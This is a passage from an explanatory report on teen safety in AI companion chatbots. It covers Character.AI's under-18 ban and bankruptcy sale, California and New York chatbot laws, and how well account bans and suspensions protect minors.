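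These posts cannot show how most teenagers reacted to Character.AI's ban. The researchers searched for terms related to attachment and overuse, so the sample leans towards strong feelings. A language model inferred which posts came from teenagers. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the teenager labels it applied were correct, but it missed about 26% of the posts that should have had one.

A user's grief is also weak evidence that a ban was wrong, since the people most upset by losing a companion may be those who depended on it most. Their distress is a reason to end access carefully. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that recommends giving users notice, help with the transition and a way to keep their chat histories. A company could also direct teenagers to human support before it closes the chats, and ask those who mention suicide whether they are safe.

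### Character.AI in bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it was looking for a buyer and would shut the platform down if it received no suitable bid. It expected to complete the sale by the end of November or in early December, and the service remained open in the meantime.

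CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.ai's intellectual property. Brinsa reported on 30 November that another bidder had offered $10 million for a package that included the app, its user accounts and users' chats. That offer depended on the court allowing the sale of the chats without users' renewed consent. Teenagers who confided in a character before the ban could therefore have their chats sold to a company they had never heard of.

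State attorneys general have told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In their filing, they reserve the right to object but do not yet oppose a sale. The under-18 ban began as company policy, so a new owner might be able to reverse it unless the sale terms or the law prevent that.

### What the law requires

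California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for products such as customer-service bots. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

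When an operator "knows" a user is a minor, the law also requires it to tell the user that they are talking to AI, and to remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or statements that encourage the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law does not require age verification, parental alerts or a ban on open-ended chat, so OpenAI and Character.AI have both gone beyond it in some respects.

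Companies and parents could dispute what "knows" means. In the audit, ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that a user was 13, but OpenAI continued to treat the account as an adult's. A company could argue that an unverified remark in a chat is not knowledge, while a parent could answer that the company had the remark in its records and its product had responded to it.

A second California law, Assembly Bill 1043, may narrow that dispute. As signed in October 2025, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires operating systems to ask for the user's age or date of birth when someone sets up an account on a device. App developers must request the resulting age range, and once they receive it, the law treats them as knowing it. But nobody has to verify the age entered, so if a child's age is entered incorrectly, every app could receive the wrong age range.

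New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, applies to users of all ages. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires services to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13.

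State legislatures considered many more chatbot bills in 2026, so a company has to check the current law wherever it operates. Testers can easily check the three-hour reminders in a long conversation. They should also read the replies around each one, because a reminder that the chatbot is not human will do little good if the chatbot's next message says it loves the user.

### What account bans achieve

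A ban stops harmful use of one account, at least temporarily. It works best when that account is hard to replace, for example because the user has paid for it or verified their identity. A teenager can easily replace a free account, and anyone can move to another chatbot or to a model with downloadable weights that needs no account.

Suppose a company bans 1,000 people for repeated violations, and 400 return with new accounts, 300 move to another chatbot and 300 stop. If the people who returned or moved carry on as before, harmful use has fallen by only 30%, but the company could report complete success because the banned accounts produce no further violations. The company could estimate the effect better by looking for signs that a new account belongs to a banned user, though that requires more tracking and would still miss anyone who moved to another chatbot.

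Bans can also weaken the other protections for minors. A banned child's new account has no history for age prediction, no linked parent and no safety summary from earlier chats. If the child enters an adult's date of birth, they could spend up to two weeks with weaker safeguards than they had before the ban. A child banned from a general assistant may also switch to a companion app that handles crises worse.

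Suspending an account temporarily and alerting a parent avoids some of these problems. During the October test, OpenAI warned the Irish parent that it was about to pause the teenager's account. The pause still cut the teenager off from the chatbot, but an adult knew why, and the account and its history remained. For a minor at risk of self-harm, a company should normally keep the account in the teen version, limit what the account can do and make sure the child can still reach crisis help. Permanent bans are easier to justify against adults who sell jailbreaks or use them to hurt other people.
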